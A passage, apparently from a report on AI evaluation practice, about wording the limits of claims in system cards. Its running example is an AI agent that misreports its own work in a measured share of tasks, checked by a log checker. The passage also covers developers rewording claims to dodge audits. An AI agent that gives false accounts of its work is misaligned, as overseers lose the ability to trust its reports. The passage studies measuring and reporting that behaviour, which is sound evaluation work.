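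Simons, Shoda and Lindsay ask authors to list known limits and those that experts would consider plausible, but not everything that might conceivably matter. Authors would then add a standard sentence saying they have no reason to expect other limits. This is a proposal and doesn't show that such statements change what readers conclude.

### Objections to restricted claims

A list of fifteen limitations doesn't help a manager decide whether to release an agent unless it indicates which ones could change the decision. "The model rarely misreports its work" doesn't help either, but an interval can. If the manager expects 100,000 tasks a month that resemble the test, an interval of 0.2% to 2.2% for the rate of false reports means about 200 to 2,200 of them a month. The manager can then ask whether the company could cope with 2,200 and, if not, keep the log checker on or start with fewer customers.

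Evaluators can also make a firm recommendation without making a stronger claim about the model. For example, they can write, "We recommend release with the log checker on, because we can't rule out a rate above 2%." This separates what they know from what they think the company should do, so a manager who is willing to take more risk can disagree with only the recommendation.

Others object, often correctly, that readers skip the caveats anyway. *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), which reports an experiment with 924 people on the probability terms used in US intelligence, notes that readers often ignore numerical guidelines supplied alongside a text. That is a reason to put the most important limit in the sentence that people will quote. In the IPCC survey, people understood the words better when the numbers appeared beside them than when they had to consult a table. A limitation on page 90 of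 a system card is even easier to miss than a table, but a journalist who copies "3 of 400 test tasks" also copies the sample size and the word "test".

A number may also look more certain than the evidence allows. According to Budescu, most people avoid precise figures for this reason. "3 of 400" is better than "0.75%", which looks exact even though it is based on only 3 cases. The interval helps, but it can create false confidence if readers think it covers every source of error. An evaluator who has no basis for a number about deployment shouldn't invent one. Using words instead doesn't remove the problem, because readers will turn "rarely" into a number of their own.

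The most worrying objection is that careful wording can hide a bad result. Suppose a developer promised customers that the agent would misreport at most 2% of its work, then measured 3.75% in realistic sessions. It could still publish "In our standard test, the agent misreported 0.75% of tasks." That would be true, but readers who hadn't seen the promise wouldn't know the developer had abandoned it. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe a related tactic, "restricted-claim shopping", in which a developer rewords a claim until the audit no longer contradicts it.

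Printing the original claim beside the restricted one makes this harder, as does fixing the limit before the test, which TRACE requires for claims that set one. Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a public register with an entry for each claim in a system card, linked to its evidence, so that later audits could revise it. They accept that readers would still have to notice when a claim had become weaker. An author can help by first stating what the report no longer claims: "We no longer claim a rate below 2% in deployment, because we measured 3.75% in realistic sessions."
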